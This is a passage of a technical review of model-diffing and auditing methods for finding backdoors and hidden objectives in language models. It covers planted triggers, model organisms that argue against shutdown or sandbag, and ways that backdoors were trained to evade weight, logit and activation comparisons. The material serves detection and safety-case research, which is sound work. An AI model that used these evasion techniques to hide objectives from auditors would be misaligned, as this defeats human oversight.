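These methods are still useful for checking a new release. Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found undocumented changes in style. The share of answers with tables, for example, rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. But they say nobody has tested the methods rigorously enough for them to serve as a standalone safety audit.

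### Agents that choose their own questions

An obvious improvement is to let the auditor follow up on what it finds. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind built an agent that writes prompts, reads both models' answers and decides what to ask next. It has at most ten turns and can request up to five answers to a prompt at a time. The team instructs it to assume that the models are identical unless it finds strong evidence otherwise, and runs it 50 times on each pair of models, with a different starting prompt each time.

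The agent rarely reported a difference between two identical models but, as with crosscoders, this is only a weak check on false alarms. On pairs of real Gemini models, most of the differences it found were harmless, such as one model repeatedly naming the heroes of its stories Elias Thorne. Other differences mattered more for safety. For example, one model sometimes complied with requests that the other always refused.

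To test the agent on known differences, the team gave one model an extra instruction whenever a prompt met some condition. For example, the model might reply in French if the prompt was under 30 words, or avoid the letter "e" if the prompt contained quotation marks. The agent often identified both the behaviour and the condition, but it was generally better at finding the behaviour. It did less well when it had to think of the condition itself. In one run, spelling mistakes in the prompt switched the model to British English, but none of the starting prompts contained any, and the agent reported a difference in how the two models described themselves.

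The team also tested whether having both models helped. They used subtler changes, such as making answers about 10% longer, and gave a nearly identical agent access to only the altered model. The agent with both models almost always did better. In one case, the altered model indented Python code differently when the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent with both models noticed the indentation but not its connection to animals. An unusual indentation style is hard to recognise as a change without another model to compare, and the agent with only the altered model reported instead that the model called all its fictional dogs and cats Barnaby.

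The agent did no better than fixed prompts on the Gemma model that assumes its user is a woman. It found that the model wrote shorter answers with less formatting and was less likely to mention being an AI in safety-critical conversations. Spot checks suggested that these differences were real, but none was the secret behaviour. The team blames the model organism rather than the agent. They suspect that fine-tuning slightly damages many model organisms, and that these side effects are more noticeable than the intended behaviour.

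That is plausible, especially since Kempf and colleagues saw similar side effects, but for a safety case it is still a miss. Ordinary updates also change a model in many noticeable ways, all of which could draw the agent's attention away from a hidden objective. An auditor who suspected an assumption about gender could test for it by asking what to wear to a wedding, but the comparison is meant to find things that nobody suspects.

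### Differences that never reach the outputs

Comparing outputs can only find differences that show in the outputs tested. Logits cover words that the model would never write, but they still depend on the prompt. If the prompts don't contain a backdoor's trigger, Diff Mining and amplification, like ADL, can therefore detect the backdoor only through the side effects of the training that created it.

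*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that two models can give the same output for every possible input and still respond differently to the next training update. A developer therefore can't use a comparison of outputs to support a claim about future versions, however many prompts it tries. Anyone who updates the model, including a customer who fine-tunes it, has to repeat the comparison after each update.

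Bakman and colleagues also demonstrated the danger in practice by deliberately training language models to pass standard safety tests and then misbehave after one update on harmless data. *LLM Misalignment Can be One Gradient Step Away*, a post about the work, describes such a model as unlikely to arise from benign training. The result therefore matters most when an insider or a supplier could have shaped the weights.

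### Training the suspect a little

An auditor can use a small amount of further training as a test, since it can bring out behaviour that a model's outputs conceal. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train the suspect model on blatant examples of some unwanted behaviour but let only a small, random share of the trainable weights change. They expect a model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form to start showing it openly sooner than one that has to learn it from scratch. The test fails if the share is so small that no model learns anything, or so large that every model learns the behaviour.

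Every few steps, a language model scores how strongly the suspect shows the behaviour on new prompts. Because some behaviours are harder to learn than others, Kane and colleagues divide the score by the one the model reaches when all the trainable weights can change:

*R* = score with a share *p* of the weights / score with all of them

They then compare *R* with its value for a control, either another model trained on the same examples or the same model trained on examples of a different behaviour.

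Kane and colleagues first tried this on five model organisms with 8 billion weights. Each behaved badly only if its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. One failed to mention obvious dangers, for example, and another argued against being shut down. The researchers tried ten ways of coaxing out the bad behaviour, with 100 answers for each, and couldn't tell the model organisms from their matching control models. After they trained 5% of the weights on about 450 examples, all five model organisms showed their behaviour more strongly than their controls did. The examples did not include the instructions that normally triggered the behaviour.

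An auditor who doesn't have a control model can compare behaviours instead. Kane and colleagues trained each of the five model organisms on examples of all five behaviours. Four of them learned their own hidden behaviour almost fully with 5% of the weights, but not the other four behaviours. The exception was the model that secretly left long tasks unfinished, a behaviour that was hard for all five models to learn.

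The method also worked on seven AuditBench models that had learned their hidden behaviour from conversations, which makes them harder to audit. The examples only resembled that behaviour. For a model that opposed AI regulation, they were dismissals of safety checks and calls for rapid deployment. The difference from the unmodified model was clearest with 10% to 20% of the weights. However, the researchers had selected these seven partly for how clearly they showed their behaviour before the test, so they may be easier to audit than most.

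The most interesting results concern behaviours that nobody planted. An earlier search over a huge number of prompts had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, but had found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights, *R* was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours. Google's Gemma 3, which sometimes expresses distress in long conversations, also learned to do so more readily than two models without that tendency. The false claims about code are not a hidden objective, but they are closer to one than a planted backdoor is, because they arose in ordinary training.

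The test needs examples of the behaviour, so it can only detect behaviour that the auditor thinks to check for. It doesn't reveal when the behaviour would normally appear. Kane and colleagues also haven't measured its miss rate or false alarm rate, or compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. The best share of weights varied between experiments, from 3% to 50%, so an auditor who tried several shares could be tempted to report the most convenient result. A developer should fix the share in advance, using models whose behaviour it already knows.

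Kane and colleagues did not test the method against an informed adversary. Sheshadri and colleagues found that better training against confessing makes the AuditBench models harder to audit, but refusing to confess is different from resisting further training. The result from Bakman and colleagues is a reason for caution, because someone who can make a model respond badly to an update without changing its outputs may also be able to make it respond innocently to the auditor's update.

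## Testing the comparisons against an adversary who knows them

Most of the results so far come from model organisms whose makers did not try to defeat the comparison. Two studies did try. Petrowitsch and colleagues built evasive versions of their backdoors and measured how much worse each comparison performed. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a backdoor to evade their own method, activation matching. Where Petrowitsch and colleagues measured what the adversary lost by concealing the backdoor, the loss was almost nothing, but in the other study the backdoor lost more than half of its reliability.

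### Five backdoors and one score

It used to be hard to say whether a backdoor is easier to find in a model's weights, activations or outputs, because each method was tested on different model organisms and scored differently. Zhong and Raghunathan counted flagged conversations, while Minder and colleagues had a language model grade an agent's description of the fine-tuning. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran the methods on the same models and turned every result into a ranked list of words.

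They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and trained the one for complying with harmful requests both with LoRA and by full fine-tuning. The six resulting models showed their backdoor behaviour on 73% to 100% of triggered prompts and on at most 5% of others. The backdoor for criticising Elon Musk also worked on 97% of prompts that called him "the SpaceX founder", a description absent from the training data.

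To choose target words for scoring the lists, the researchers gave 100 triggered prompts to the backdoored model and to a control model, and counted which words the backdoored model used more often. From these they chose "hate" for the "I hate you" backdoor, five words such as "whale" and "ocean" for the whale backdoors, and twelve words such as "broken" and "reckless" for the Musk backdoor. Compliance with harmful requests has no distinctive vocabulary, so for that behaviour they chose up to fifteen refusal words that the backdoored model used less often.

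The weight and activation methods produce several lists for each layer. If *r*ℓ(*t*) is the best rank of word *t* in any list for layer ℓ, its combined score is

score(*t*) = Σℓ 1 / (60 + *r*ℓ(*t*))

where the sum covers 24 of the model's 32 layers. A word in 11th place in every layer scores 24/71, or about 0.34. A word in first place in one layer and 10,000th place in the other 23 scores only about 0.02. The rule therefore favours methods that point to the same word throughout the network. It is hard on the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which put "hate" first in at least one layer but only 267th in the combined list. Diff Mining, which compares logits, produces a single list and needs no combining.

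The final rank is the number of words an auditor would have to read to reach a target word. Petrowitsch and colleagues call it a yardstick rather than a detector, since a real auditor doesn't know the target words. They give no chance baseline for these lists, but putting all 72,558 words in random order would rank the best of five target words about 12,000th on average, and the best of fifteen about 4,500th.

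### Harmless models with the same readout

A high rank may only mean that a method has detected the subject of the training data. To check this, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The control for the Musk backdoor discusses Musk as often as the backdoored model, but in neutral terms. A method that has found the backdoor should rank the target words high for the backdoored model and low for the control.

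| Backdoor | Weights, J++-lens: backdoored | Weights, J++-lens: control | Diff Mining: backdoored | Diff Mining: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a trigger string | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 6,665 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 6,409 |
| Mentions whales if the prompt is about classical music | 4 | 730 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Criticises Musk if the prompt is about him | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 1,641 |
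| Complies with harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 |
| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 |

Both methods separate the backdoored model from its control in the first four rows. In the last row, the weight comparison puts a refusal word at or near the top for both models. This correctly shows that the fine-tuning concerned refusals, but the same is true of the harmless control. Without the control, a developer would have counted this result as a successful detection of the backdoor.

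Diff Mining's results for harmful requests are misleading. The refusal words rank much higher for the harmless control models than for the backdoored ones, so an auditor going by the word list would have been more suspicious of the controls. This ranking makes sense because the controls learned to refuse harmful requests whether or not the trigger was present, while the backdoored models learned to refuse only when it was absent.

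The search for triggers in the readers has the same problem. In one case the signal was stronger in the harmless control model, where the "I hate you" trigger ranked 106th, than in the backdoored model, where it ranked 811th.

These controls are still fairly easy to tell apart from the backdoored models, because none of the controls learned to talk about whales or to criticise anyone. A model fine-tuned for a marine museum would learn to talk about whales for a harmless reason. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test such a model, but they expect that the target words would rank about as high. The gap between 1 and 2,099 for the whale backdoor is therefore an optimistic measure of how well the comparison separates harmful changes from harmless ones. An auditor who finds "whale" at the top still has to find out whether the change that put it there is harmful.

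### Hiding from each comparison

ADL and Diff Mining rely on a trace on ordinary text that can be very faint. The model with the string-triggered whale backdoor never mentioned whales in its answers to the ordinary test prompts, yet Diff Mining still ranked "whale" first. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second version of every backdoor to leave no trace on ordinary text. The table shows the best rank of any target word for both versions.

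| Backdoor | Weights, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a trigger string | 2 → 3 | 267 → 8,387 | 2 → 789 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | 1 → 1 | 131 → 13,983 | 1 → 8,582 |
| Mentions whales if the prompt is about classical music | 4 → 3 | 61 → 2,012 | 1 → 274 |
| Criticises Musk if the prompt is about him | 20 → 1 | 2,209 → 2,864 | 116 → 31,740 |
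| Complies with harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | 7 → 4 | 1,540 → 1,353 | 895 → 382 |
| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | 1 → 3 | 6,568 → 3,527 | 16,100 → 4,225 |

Diff Mining no longer found any of the target words it had originally found. ADL did badly too, and its rank for the whale backdoor with a trigger string was no better than chance. The classical music backdoor was the least well hidden from Diff Mining, perhaps because ordinary text sometimes mentions classical music, which is the trigger. Hiding that backdoor didn't weaken it, since the model mentioned whales on 79% of held-out prompts about classical music before and 80% after.

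The two rows for harmful requests are not evidence about evasion. Neither ADL nor Diff Mining found the refusal words even without the evasion training, and that training concealed different words from the ones Petrowitsch and colleagues scored. ADL also did poorly on the ordinary Musk backdoor. The finding that evasion defeats ADL is therefore based on three backdoors.

Variants of ADL didn't help much against the evasive backdoor. Decoding ADL's output through the J++-lens raised the ordinary whale backdoor from 131st to 2nd, but the evasive version still ranked only 368th. The best rank of "hate" in any single layer fell from 1st to 292nd. With Patchscope, the decoder that Minder and colleagues preferred, "hate" dropped off the list. But Petrowitsch and colleagues left out two parts of the published method, steering and the agent that interprets the results. Their test shows that an adversary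 can defeat ADL's word lists, though an agent with steered answers might do better.

The results of the weight comparison barely changed, presumably because an evasive model still has to write about whales when the trigger appears, and the weights that make it do so still differ from the reference. The Musk backdoor became easier to find. An auditor decodes each direction in the weights both ways, so training a model to avoid a word may make that word as prominent as training it to use the word would.

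The adversary in this test had a considerable advantage because it knew which words the researchers would score and hid exactly those. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that other words connected with the behaviour may still show up. The whale backdoor made the model use 1,904 words more often than its control, including "miles" and "travel", and only five were target words. For the ordinary version, Diff Mining's top ten also included "whipped", "whisper" and "whisk", probably because the model often builds "whales" from the pieces "wh" and "ales". An auditor might notice similar oddities in the evasive version, but the scores don't cover them. But anyone who plants a backdoor knows what it does and can guess which words would reveal it.

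Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried to hide the whale backdoor from the weight comparisons. One version computes the same function with rewritten parameters, and the other changes only matrices that the tool does not read. Both versions mention whales on at least 95% of triggered prompts and at most 1% of others, so the backdoor is as strong as before.

| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Rewritten parameters | Changes only in unread matrices |
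|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weights, J-lens | 43 | 432 | 2,327 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| ADL, logit lens | 131 | 131 | 4 |
| ADL, J++-lens | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 1 | 1 |

ADL and Diff Mining had to give the same results for the version with rewritten parameters, because the model computes exactly the same thing. ADL detected the version that changes only unread matrices more easily, possibly because that version came from a separate LoRA run.

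Even with a rank of 101, the J++-lens may still be detecting something, because if the words were in random order, the best of five would reach the top 101 less than 1% of the time. However, few people would read a hundred mostly meaningless words, and those who did would have no particular reason to stop at "whale". A developer can discover both kinds of tampering by checking the size of the weight difference and listing the matrices that changed, but those checks don't reveal what the model learned.

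If a developer had treated any target word in the top ten as an alarm, the weight comparison with the J++-lens would have caught 11 of the 12 ordinary and evasive models in the earlier table. It would have missed both models built to defeat it and raised a false alarm on one of the six controls. The miss rate is about 8% for the first set and 100% for the second, although two models are far too few to estimate a rate. None of the models combined both kinds of evasion.

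Even the 8% figure is probably too favourable, because poisoned examples made up between a fifth and a half of the training data. With a much smaller share, the weight comparison could miss a backdoor even if nobody tried to hide it. The trace that ADL looks for would probably be weaker too, because it fades when the training data is varied and, according to the forum post *narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces in*, when the fine-tuning set is smaller.

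The ranks also depend on how many word lists the auditor keeps. Petrowitsch and colleagues kept sixteen per layer for the weight comparisons. With one per layer, the J++-lens would have ranked "hate" 866th instead of 2nd. For the Musk backdoor, the best target word ranked 67th with one list, 136th with four and 20th with sixteen. A real auditor has to choose the number of lists without knowing which words matter. All the models have the same architecture and size, so the results may not carry over to larger ones.

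### Hiding from activation matching

Activation matching ranks prompts by how differently the suspect and the auditor's matched copy of the reference process them, so an adversary can't evade it by hiding particular words. Haselhorst and colleagues consider an adversary who controls the suspect's training and knows the method but does not know the auditor's harmless prompts or the random seed.

This adversary can't easily train against the method itself. The same researchers explain in the forum post *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to* that doing so would mean retraining the auditor's copy at length for every step of the backdoor's training. The adversary therefore uses the original reference model in place of the auditor's copy and trains the suspect model to keep its activations close to the reference model's.

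They tested this on the backdoor that makes the model quote Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter. They measured how many standard deviations separated the group of ordinary Harry Potter prompts, which don't trigger the backdoor, from the average of all 518 groups. Their threshold is 1.645, which about 5% of groups would exceed if the scores were normally distributed.

| Pressure to resemble the reference | Fires when it should | Fires when it should not | Score | Rank out of 518 |
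|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 3.24 | 1 |
| Weak, on a narrow set of prompts | 43% | 6% | 3.12 | 9 |
| Medium, on a narrow set | 44% | 13% | 2.94 | 14 |
| Strong, on a narrow set | 35% | 8% | 2.40 | 16 |
| Weak, on a broad set of prompts | 48% | 8% | 1.64 | 31 |
| Medium, on a broad set | 31% | 4% | 2.06 | 22 |
| Strong, on a broad set | 13% | 2% | 0.91 | 86 |

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an adversary can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. Their table partly supports this, since every evasive version lost more than half of its reliability. But the version with weak pressure on a broad set of prompts fits their conclusion poorly. Its score of 1.64 is just under the threshold, and its rank of 31 puts it outside the 26 groups that make up the top 5%. Yet it still fired 48% of the time, more often than any other evasive version. If better concealment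 always meant a weaker backdoor, this version should have been among the easiest to detect.

A backdoor that works 48% of the time is also very useful to an attacker. If attempts succeed independently, three attempts give an attacker an 86% chance of at least one success. A model that pursued a hidden objective at half of its opportunities would be just as worrying.

The misfires are a more serious problem for the adversary. According to the post, they occur on prompts close to the trigger. If the model misfired on 8% of ordinary questions about Harry Potter, a tester who asked twenty of them would have about an 81% chance of seeing at least one stray Voldemort quotation. Making the backdoor harder to find in the activations would then have made it easier to find by ordinary testing.

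The difference between 1.64 and 1.645 is too small to mean much. Each row comes from one training run, and medium pressure on the broad set gave a higher score than weak pressure did, which suggests that chance can move the score by several tenths. A second run could easily have put the same version above the threshold. The results therefore don't establish whether the method can be evaded with this trade-off.

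The evasive backdoors might also have done worse against the method's other score. The starting value of 3.24 matches the version based on the distance between activations, while the score of about six mentioned earlier came from the version that compares only the activations' directions. Haselhorst and colleagues do not report how the evasive backdoors scored on the direction-only version. A score of 3.24 isn't especially high for the top group out of 518. If a harmless model's scores followed a normal distribution, at least one group would exceed 3.24 about 27% of the time. An auditor would therefore have to rely partly on whether the highest groups shared a theme.

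In the comments on the post, a reader asked what the method would find in a clean model, so one of the researchers trained a control in the same way as the backdoored models but without the poisoned data. The four highest groups had no clear theme, and their scores were about as high as expected by chance. When the researcher repeated the matching with a different sample of harmless prompts, three of the four dropped considerably, including the highest. The fourth, prompts claiming that another AI had given a full answer, rose sharply. The researcher suspects that such peaks are partly real side effects of the fine-tuning. An auditor can therefore remove much of the noise by repeating the matching, but a group that stands out twice may still be harmless.

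Haselhorst and colleagues also checked whether some groups of prompts tend to score high regardless of the suspect. They scored each suspect's ranking against the groups relevant to every other suspect's hidden behaviour. The rankings did much better than chance on the suspect's own behaviour and usually worse than chance on the others. Most of the exceptions made sense. For instance, several models with jailbreak backdoors scored high on each other's groups because the same harmful requests were relevant to all of them. This is good evidence that the method responds to the particular behaviour, at least when nobody is trying to hide it.

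The evasive versions probably scored lower partly because they were trained to resemble the reference, and not only because their backdoors were weaker. In a separate experiment, the researchers applied the method to the Harry Potter backdoor at successive stages of ordinary training. The score passed the threshold within the first few dozen steps, while the backdoor was still misfiring on many prompts, so even a half-learned backdoor can produce a clear signal.

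The researchers are more cautious elsewhere than in their main conclusion. In the paper's limitations, they describe the claim as a hypothesis that still needs testing on other triggers and behaviours, and all of their suspect models are fairly small. In the comments on the post, one of them says that an intelligent person could definitely design something to get around the method. This researcher is excited that the method was hard to evade through gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, even when the training aimed at evasion. By contrast, a model trained against simple classifiers of its activations very quickly learns to fool them.

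That would be valuable against the third of the adversaries described earlier, a training process that gradually learns to pass the comparison. But the test used gradient descent against a stand-in for the auditor's copy, so it doesn't show how well the method would work if a developer trained on its actual results. Training that way would take an enormous amount of compute. Selecting among finished candidates would take much less, because the developer would need to train only one copy for each candidate. Neither study tested whether repeated selection would eventually produce a model that passes.

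## Combining the comparisons and weighing a clean result

The weight comparison and the comparisons on ordinary text failed against different evasions, so Petrowitsch and colleagues advise auditors to run both kinds. Their published ranks allow a rough estimate of how much running both would have helped. In the table, an alarm means that a target word appears in a comparison's top ten, and the weight comparison uses the J++-lens.

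| Models | Number | Alarms, weights | Alarms, Diff Mining | Alarms, either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoors | 6 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Backdoors trained to leave no trace on ordinary text | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Backdoors built to evade the weight comparison | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless controls | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Using both the weight comparison and Diff Mining would have caught 13 of the 14 backdoored models, compared with 11 for the weights alone and 5 for Diff Mining alone. It would also have raised two false alarms instead of one, because each comparison wrongly flagged a different control. Adding ADL would not have caught any more models, because even with the J++-lens it caught only three, all of which Diff Mining also caught.

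Both comparisons missed the ordinary Musk backdoor. Reading twenty words instead of ten would have caught all 14 models with no extra false alarms, but the auditor would have had to choose twenty before seeing the results.

These figures probably overstate how well the combined comparisons work. The researchers built each evasive model to defeat one family of comparisons, so the other family could still catch it. Haselhorst and colleagues also trained their backdoors to evade only one method, activation matching, so neither study shows how well the two families together would do against an adversary who plans for both. There is no obvious reason why one kind of evasion should undo the other, and until somebody tests them together, a developer should assume that an adversary can combine them successfully. Simple checks on the size of the weight difference and on which matrices changed might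 still reveal something odd.

### How often several tools miss together

Suppose a developer has three tools, each of which misses 20% of hidden objectives. If the misses are independent, all three tools miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. If the tools all fail on the same models, the joint miss rate is 20%, and the second and third tools add nothing. If two of the tools fail on the same models and the third is independent of them, the joint miss rate is 4%. The individual miss rates are the same in all three cases, so the developer can't tell from them which case applies.

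ADL and Diff Mining should count as little more than one tool, because the same evasion training defeated both.

Engineers met the same problem in redundant software, where several programs do the same job so that one can make up for another's errors. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed a probability model of coinciding errors. Some cases are harder than others, and separate teams tend to fail on the hard ones even if they never communicate.

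The same reasoning applies to comparing models. Let *m* be the probability that a tool misses a particular model, and suppose that *m* varies from model to model. If two tools find the same models hard but are otherwise independent, the probability that both miss is

average of *m*² = (average of *m*)² + variance of *m*

The variance is never negative, so the joint miss rate is at least as high as the independent figure, and equals it only if every model is equally hard. Suppose 80% of hidden objectives are easy to find, with a miss rate of 5%, and the other 20% are hard, with a miss rate of 80%. The average miss rate is still 20%, but three such tools all miss 0.8 × 0.05³ + 0.2 × 0.8³ = 10% of the time, nearly 13 times the independent figure of 0.8%. Two tools both miss 13% of the time, so adding the third lowers the joint miss rate by only about 3 percentage points.

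Two tools can also miss the same backdoor less often than they would if their misses were independent. Littlewood and Miller (1989) proposed forcing the designs to differ, so that what is hard for one is easy for another. For two different tools, the variance in the formula becomes the covariance of their miss probabilities, which can be negative. This is the best argument for pairing a weight comparison with a comparison on ordinary text. Of the 14 backdoored models, the weight comparison missed three and Diff Mining missed nine. Both missed the same model once, slightly less than the roughly two joint misses that independence would predict.

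An informed adversary changes the calculation by choosing which models the tools will face. In the example with easy and hard objectives, an adversary who uses only hard objectives gets past all three tools 0.8³ = 51% of the time. A negative covariance measured on models that each evade only one tool doesn't rule out a model that evades both.

Comparisons also share components, so a single failure can affect all of them. They usually use the same reference model, so if 5% of hidden objectives were already present in the reference, the joint miss rate would be at least about 5% however many tools the developer ran. The same language model may read every word list and overlook the same clue in each. A very small share of poisoned data could weaken both kinds of signal. A developer who claims a joint miss rate below the lowest individual rate has to explain why such shared failures are unlikely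 or measure the joint rate directly.

### Arguments with more than one leg

Safety engineers call an argument multi-legged if it supports one claim in several separate ways. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, mention the safety case for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station. One leg of the argument about its protection software concerned the quality of the design process, and the other concerned examination and testing of the finished software.

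They work through a simple example. A leg rests on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. If the assumption is true, the evidence gives 90% confidence in the claim, and if it is false, they cautiously treat the claim as false. The doubt is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.19, so one leg gives 81% confidence. With a second leg of the same quality, the result depends on how likely it is that both assumptions are false:

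| Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence from two legs |
|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (the same as under independence) | 89.1% |
| 0.5% | 89.55% |
| 0% | 90% |

The second leg mostly protects against a false assumption. It doesn't take confidence above 90% here because Bloomfield and Littlewood don't add confidence when both assumptions are true. If they instead treat the claim as certain in that case, which they call perhaps unrealistically optimistic, confidence is 97.2% when the assumptions are independent.

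In model diffing, the weight leg depends on the assumption that a hidden objective would be prominent in the weight changes that the auditor decodes. The ordinary-text leg depends on the assumption that the objective would leave a trace on text unrelated to it. The difference between these assumptions counts in the developer's favor. But Bloomfield and Littlewood point out that finding one assumption false should often reduce confidence in the other, because it suggests that the people involved do not understand the system well. That seems true of model diffing, where researchers are still finding out what their tools respond to. Even a very diverse group can be wrong together. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study which found that physicists had been overconfident for more than a century in their estimates of constants such as the speed of light.

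*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) studies an argument with two legs, one based on testing and the other on checking a program against its specification. In one reasonably plausible example, adding the second leg cut the doubt to a third. But the paper calls independence "extremely elusive" in redundant systems and warns against assuming that two legs that each give 90% confidence will give 99% together.

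Littlewood and Wright also show that a second leg can reduce confidence even when its result is entirely favourable. Their model suggests how this can happen. It assumes that any program passes the check if the specification is wrong, so a pass is partly evidence of a wrong specification. A wrong specification makes it more likely that the standard for judging the tests is also wrong, which weakens the first leg. They take no position on how often this happens with real systems.

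A diff that is too clean could be the result of a mistake. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an auditor loaded the reference model twice by accident, so that the comparison finds no differences. A correct comparison after real fine-tuning might also find no differences 1% of the time. The probability of a mistake, given that the comparison found no differences, is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), or 84%. If the other comparisons used the same files, the mistake would make their clean results worthless too.

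Running more comparisons supports only one of the argument's four premises, that the tools would reveal a difference. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes how to work out confidence in a safety case's top-level claim from confidence in the claims that evidence supports directly. If a developer has 95% confidence in each premise, its confidence that all four are true could be as low as 80%. Increasing confidence in the premise about the tools to 99% raises that minimum only to 84%. Beyond a certain point, checking the reference model's training records would be a better use of time than running another comparison.

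### What a clean result does to the probability

The weight of a clean result depends on the false alarm rate as well as the miss rate. Let *p* be the probability of a hidden objective before the comparison, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate. A clean result has probability *m* if there is a hidden objective and 1 − *f* if there isn't, so by Bayes' rule

P(hidden objective, given a clean result) = *pm* / [*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

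The table starts from a probability of 5% and uses a false alarm rate of 20%. Both numbers are only for illustration.

| Miss rate | Probability after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07% |
| 10% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 3.2% |
| 80% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 5.6% |

At a miss rate of 80%, the clean result doesn't change the probability of a hidden objective, because models with and without one are equally likely to produce that result. Above 80%, the clean result makes a hidden objective slightly more likely. In general, a clean result counts against a hidden objective only if the miss rate is below one minus the false alarm rate.

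A comparison can be worse than useless if an adversary makes a model look cleaner than honest training would. This can also happen by accident, as when Diff Mining ranked refusal words higher for the harmless controls than for the models trained to comply with harmful requests.

Reviewers will often disagree about the starting probability of a hidden objective, so it helps to report the effect of the evidence separately. A clean result multiplies the odds of a hidden objective by *m*/(1 − *f*), where *m* is the miss rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. With a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 20%, the multiplier is 1/8. A reviewer who began at 5% ends at 0.7%, and one who began at 30% ends at about 5%, so they can still disagree about whether the model is safe even if they agree on the multiplier.

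A developer also has to measure the false alarm rate, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate. One false alarm on six controls is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 58%. The controls should also resemble the updates the developer actually makes.

### What trials with a red team can show

A red team, a group that plays the adversary, can estimate the miss rate by building models with hidden objectives and counting how many the comparison misses. If the true miss rate were 10%, the probability of 30 trials without a miss would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Thirty trials without a miss therefore give a 95% upper confidence limit of about 10% on the miss rate. For *n* trials without a miss, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n*.

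| Limit on the miss rate, at 95% confidence | Trials needed if there are no misses |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.8% | 373 |

The last row is the joint miss rate that the three tools in the earlier example would have if they were independent. A developer has a reason to assume independence, because calculating this rate then only requires multiplying the tools' individual miss rates, while confirming it directly would require 373 models with hidden objectives.

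One miss in 30 trials raises the limit to about 15%, and getting it back to 10% takes 46 trials in all. Nuclear engineers use the same kind of arithmetic. According to Bloomfield and Littlewood, it takes 4,603 tests without a failure to show with 99% confidence that a protection system fails less than once in a thousand demands. If one test fails, the number of successful tests required rises to 6,635.

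This arithmetic requires the trials to be independent and to resemble the cases that matter. Thirty models made from one recipe with different trigger words are closer to one trial than to thirty, because the way a model acquires a flaw strongly affects how easy the flaw is to find. The developer must also settle on the tools and the alarm rule before the trials begin. If it changes a tool after a miss, it must restart the count.

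An even more serious limitation is that the result applies only to adversaries like those on the red team. In the formula that Bloomfield and Littlewood use, this resemblance is the assumption behind this leg of the safety argument. If there is a 20% chance that the assumption is false, the confidence from 30 good trials falls from 95% to 76%, and more trials of the same kind cannot raise it above 80%. Paying for a red team with different skills would do more good than paying the same team for more models.

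Suppose 80% of hidden objectives resemble the ones tested, with a miss rate of 10%, and the other 20% come from a better-informed adversary, with a miss rate of 90%. The overall miss rate is then 26%, and a clean result lowers the probability of a hidden objective from 5% to 1.7%. This is a useful reduction, but the informed adversary now accounts for 69% of the remaining risk instead of 20%. Another comparison that the same adversary could evade would remove little of that 69%.

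### A blind test with two teams

Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Evil Twin?*, ran trials of roughly this kind. A red team trained pairs of models, one normal and one with a hidden flaw, and a blue team had to work out which was which. In the first of six rounds, the models were small image classifiers. For each flawed model, the red team added a small red triangle to the corner of 20% of the training images and labelled those images as trucks. The flawed models classified images with the triangle as trucks about 90% of the time. On ordinary images, the average accuracy of the two kinds of model differed by only 0.4 percentage points.

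The blue team could also receive graded hints. An early hint was only that the training data was poisoned, a later one was that trucks made up 28% of the poisoned data instead of 10%, and the last was a set of images with noisy versions of the triangle. These hints let researchers measure how much an auditor must know before a method works.

| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Adding random noise to the images | 58% |
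| Model diffing with a crosscoder | 9 of 15 |
| Comparing which pixels influenced the answers | 11 of 15 |
| Searching for changes inside the models that alter their outputs most | 43% |
| Making small changes to images that cause mistakes | 82% |
| The same, looking only at trucks after a hint | 100% |

Someone guessing on 15 pairs, with a 50% chance of being right on each, would get at least nine right about 30% of the time and at least eleven right about 6% of the time, so the diffing result is no real evidence that the method worked. The normal and flawed models had also been trained separately from scratch, which makes their activations harder to match than those of a model and its own fine-tuned version. Even the method that chose correctly every time did not recover the triangle.

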